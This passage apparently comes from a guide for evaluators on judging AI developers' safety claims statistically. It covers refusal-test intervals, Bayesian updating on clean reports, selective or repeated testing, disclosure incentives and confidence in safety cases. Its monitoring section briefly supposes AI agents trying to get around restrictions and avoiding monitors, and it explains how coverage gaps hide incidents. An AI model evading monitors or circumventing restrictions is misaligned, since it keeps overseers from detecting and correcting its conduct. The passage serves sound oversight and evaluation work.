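This is the *rule of three*. For 2,000 prompts the result is 0.15%, so a model with a perfect score could still answer about one dangerous request in 670.

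The evaluator can estimate how many dangerous requests a model would answer in use by multiplying these rates by the number of such requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends. Out of a million dangerous requests, the model with ten failures would answer between 2,400 and 9,200, and the one with a perfect score might still answer 1,500. Most public requests have nothing to do with weapons. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, a billion requests would include 100,000 dangerous ones, and the model with ten failures would answer 240 to 920 of them.

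The totals also depend on what counts as a failure. In the same research, one model failed to refuse in about 14% of its answers, while another produced nonsense in about 6%. The comparison between the two models changed with the definition of failure.

Chance affects the randomised study even more, because it has far fewer participants than the refusal test has prompts. If 15 of 100 people succeed with the system and 12 of 100 with search alone, the difference is three points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +12. That interval includes the five-point limit, so the study can't show that the developer met the goal. With the same success rates, the evaluator would need about 2,240 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to five points. A study with 100 people per group can also miss a real problem. If the true difference were nine points, the measured difference would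 still be five points or less about a quarter of the time.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

The interval for the refusal rate is valid only if the 2,000 prompts are a random sample of the dangerous requests people will make. They aren't, because the developer's staff wrote them. If real attackers use long conversations and succeed 5% of the time, the true refusal rate is far outside the interval.

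The calculation also treats each prompt as an independent trial. If the staff wrote ten versions of each of 200 questions, the model may refuse all ten versions of a question or answer all ten. The evidence is then closer to one failure in 200, for which the interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

Asking each prompt only once can hide failures too. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), researchers ran prompts 20 times on a small Llama model and treated the majority result as correct. A single run matched that result 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95%. Reducing the randomness in a model's choice of words doesn't remove the problem. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small model still failed about 5.5% of the time at the least random setting.

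Repeated answers can also help an evaluator predict failures that a small test would miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, even when that chance was tiny. They took the ten riskiest prompts in a small set, fitted a line to show how the risk grew with the number of prompts, and extended the line to much larger sets. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

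A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten is too coarse to test a precise limit, but a board could learn from it that a clean test of 900 prompts missed a serious problem. Jones and most of the other researchers worked at Anthropic and tested its models. They drew the small and large sets from the same source and assumed that attackers don't adapt, so their forecasts may be too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal.

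### Updating on a clean report

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the goal is unmet before she begins. Her assessment has a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If she assessed 1,000 developers in this position, she could expect these results:

| | Goal unmet | Goal met |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 100 | 900 |
| Assessment reports a problem | 90 | 45 |
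| Assessment is clean | 10 | 855 |

Ten of the 865 clean reports are for developers that haven't met the goal, so a clean report lowers the chance that the goal is unmet from 10% to 1.2%. A report of a problem raises it to 67%, because 90 of the 135 developers with such reports haven't met the goal.

If π is the chance beforehand, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm rate, then:

chance unmet after a clean report = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

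With a detection probability of 0.3, the chance falls only from 10% to 7.6%, because an assessment that misses most problems will usually find none whether or not the developer has met the goal.

The same calculation is often easier in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a clean report multiplies the odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this ratio to show why a high rate of successful attacks doesn't make a test good. Suppose a team of specialists can break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If they fail to break the developer's system, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If they could instead break 85% of safe systems, the same failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

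Kaur also calculated that 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds that a model fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5%. By the same formula, it would take about 139,000 prompts to halve the odds that the failure rate is one in 100,000 rather than one in 200,000. If the harm is that rare and severe, the developer will need other evidence, such as attacks by specialists that succeed much more often on unsafe systems than on safe ones.

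### Missing results and repeated tests

The 1.2% figure assumes that the evaluator hears about every adverse result. Suppose half of them never reach her, and she can't tell those cases from clean ones. Of the 90 developers whose assessments correctly found a problem, 45 now appear clean, along with the ten whose problems the assessment missed. Half of the 45 false alarms also go unreported. On average, 932.5 developers appear clean, and 55 of them haven't met the goal, so the chance that the goal is unmet falls only to 5.9%.

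In the formula, she can multiply both d and f by the share of adverse results that reach her. If the detection probability is 0.3 and half the adverse results are missing, the chance falls from 10% to 8.8%.

Repeating a test can have a similar effect. The biology developer requires at least 1,980 refusals out of 2,000 before a release. A model that answers about 1.35% of such prompts would fall short on average, but would still pass about one time in ten. If the staff tried it on five fresh sets of prompts, the chance of at least one pass would be:

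1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A safe system would almost certainly pass at least once in five tries. So if the developer reports only that the system passed, and the evaluator knows the developer may have run the test five times, the chance that the goal is unmet falls from 10% to 4.4% rather than 1.2%.

This assumes the five tries are independent. If the staff reuse the same prompts, the scores will vary less and a lucky pass will usually be less likely.

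Repeating tests is useful when the developer reports every run. Five sets with ten failures each would total 50 failures in 10,000 prompts, and the interval would narrow to between about 0.37% and 0.66%.

### Correcting a count for gaps in monitoring

An evaluator may also have a count of incidents, such as cases in which an AI agent tried to get around a restriction. The count leaves out incidents in activity that nobody monitored and those that the monitors missed. If the unmonitored activity is similar to the rest, she can correct for both:

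estimated incidents = incidents noticed / (share of activity monitored × share of monitored incidents noticed)

Suppose a developer's coverage is between 75% and 94%, the range from the summer pilot at OpenAI. Suppose also that its monitors detect 80% of the incidents within that coverage, and that staff record 12 incidents. The estimated total is 12/(0.94 × 0.8), or about 16, at 94% coverage and 12/(0.75 × 0.8), or 20, at 75% coverage.

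The estimate assumes that the monitors detect 80% of incidents, and this assumption affects the result more than the uncertainty about coverage does. If they detect only 40%, the estimate doubles to between 32 and 40. The evaluator can measure this share by planting harmless test incidents and counting how many the monitors detect.

The correction fails if incidents occur at a different rate in unmonitored activity. Developers may leave unusual tools or experimental projects unmonitored, where agents could be more likely to misbehave, and some agents may avoid the monitors. Suppose incidents are ten times as common in unmonitored activity. The estimated total then rises from 16 to about 25 with 94% coverage, and from 20 to 65 with 75% coverage. She can't learn this ratio from the monitored records, so she would need to switch monitoring on for a random sample of the activity it usually misses.

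### What silence implies

Sometimes the developer says nothing about a test. In economics, the *unravelling argument* holds that readers should take silence as bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman who can reveal or conceal each of several facts about his product but can't lie. If the buyer can tell when he is concealing something, she should assume it is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same result that year, according to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides.

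Suppose ten developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, and each knows only its own. If readers assume that a developer that doesn't publish has the average score of 5.5, those with 6 or more will publish. The remaining developers average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish. The rest average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with 2 publishes too, leaving only the developer with 1, which has nothing to gain from publishing.

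Each step depends on conditions that may not hold for AI developers. *Disclosure models* explains that readers can treat silence as the worst news only if they know the developer has a result and if publishing it has no downside. A developer may never have run the test, or may worry that the details of a biology result would help an attacker. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can also check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", but outsiders can rarely check such a statement from a developer. Milgrom suggested that later work study sellers who hold an unknown number of facts.

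Suppose a buyer has time for only a few facts about a product. The salesman shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed. Similarly, if a developer publishes five of ten comparable refusal rates and the lowest is 99.5%, a sceptical reader should assume that the other five are 99.5% or lower, but she can do so only if she knows that there were ten.

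A list of planned tests therefore makes a missing result much more informative. Suppose the evaluator knows that the developer ran the assessment, always publishes clean results and publishes half of the adverse ones. A missing result must then be adverse, which raises the chance that the goal is unmet from 10% to 67%. If the developer also withholds one result in five for innocent reasons unrelated to what it shows, a missing result raises the chance to only 22%. In both cases, a published clean result again lowers the chance to 1.2%, because the evaluator no longer confuses missing results with clean ones.

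Readers may not draw these conclusions themselves. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. Senders revealed favourable information to receivers and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted the receivers' reactions accurately, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

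A laboratory game is much simpler than a system card, but the public also gets little feedback on safety claims because it may never learn what a developer left out. An evaluator should therefore list each missing result beside the published ones and explain how its absence affects her estimate.

### Where the inputs could come from

She can estimate the detection probability and the false-alarm rate by assessing copies of the model with and without planted faults. She can estimate the share of adverse results that never reach her by comparing a dated list of planned tests with the results she received. The hardest number to justify is the probability, before she sees any results, that the developer's claim is false. Ideally, she would base it on how often similar claims by developers had turned out to be false, but few people have checked such claims thoroughly enough to provide that figure.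 She could use two starting figures, one that the developer accepts and one that its critics accept, and show the result for each.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests the Delphi method as another source of estimates. Experts give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Barrett and colleagues used language models as the experts so that other people could repeat the process. But repeating the process can reproduce its errors, and the models may share gaps in their knowledge. An evaluator should at least avoid using a model made by the developer she is assessing.

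Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in a claim that depended on seven components, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each one. They doubted that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for judgements about the future.

The calculation can also be wrong if the components are related. The evaluator's 66% confidence in her four-row plan, for example, assumed that the rows were independent. If they might not be, she can add up the doubts instead. Four doubts of 10% make 40%, so her confidence that all four rows hold is at least 60%, however they are related.

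In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) set out both methods but no longer recommend either for general use. They point out that two different kinds of evidence for the same claim should increase confidence in it, but these methods reduce it with every item added. They now choose a formula based on how the parts of an argument support each other.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

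Some engineers distrust this whole approach. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The people who proposed the methods had usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then looked for similar cases in which the method gave an implausible answer, and found at least one for nine of the twelve. They warned that the "seductive appearance of computational rigor" could lead decision-makers to trust nonsense, and wanted more validation before anyone used such methods to approve a critical system.

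Bloomfield and Rushby say their newer method avoids these counterexamples. They also argue that words can mislead people as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They concede that numbers can also do serious harm. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers were worried about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic of an argument and look for objections before they calculate anything.

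The objection is strong against a single figure such as 1.2%, because a reader may take it for a measurement. It is much weaker against a range. The evaluator can start from the clean report that gave 1.2% and change one input at a time:

| Unknown | Plausible range | Chance that the goal is unmet after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand | 5% to 30% | 0.6% to 4.3% |
| Detection probability | 0.9 down to 0.3 | 1.2% to 7.6% |
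| False-alarm rate | 0.01 to 0.20 | 1.1% to 1.4% |
| Share of adverse results that never reach her | None to half | 1.2% to 5.9% |

Suppose the board has said it would accept a chance of up to 5%. Within these ranges, either the detection probability or the missing results could change its decision alone, but neither the false-alarm rate nor the prior probability could. The evaluator should spend her remaining time on the first two, for example by planting more faults and asking for the full log of runs.

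She should also run the calculation with all the most favourable inputs, then with all the least favourable ones. Here that gives a range from about 0.5% to 29%. If she can't narrow the range, she should tell the board that the evidence doesn't settle the question, even though every report the board has seen was clean.

The most important unknown can change as she learns more. If planted faults show that the detection probability is only 0.3, the answer would stay between 7.6% and 8.8% whether or not half the adverse results are missing. The prior probability would then matter much more, since a prior of 5% would give about 4% and a prior of 30% would give about 24%. Improving the assessment would help her more than another week of looking for missing reports.
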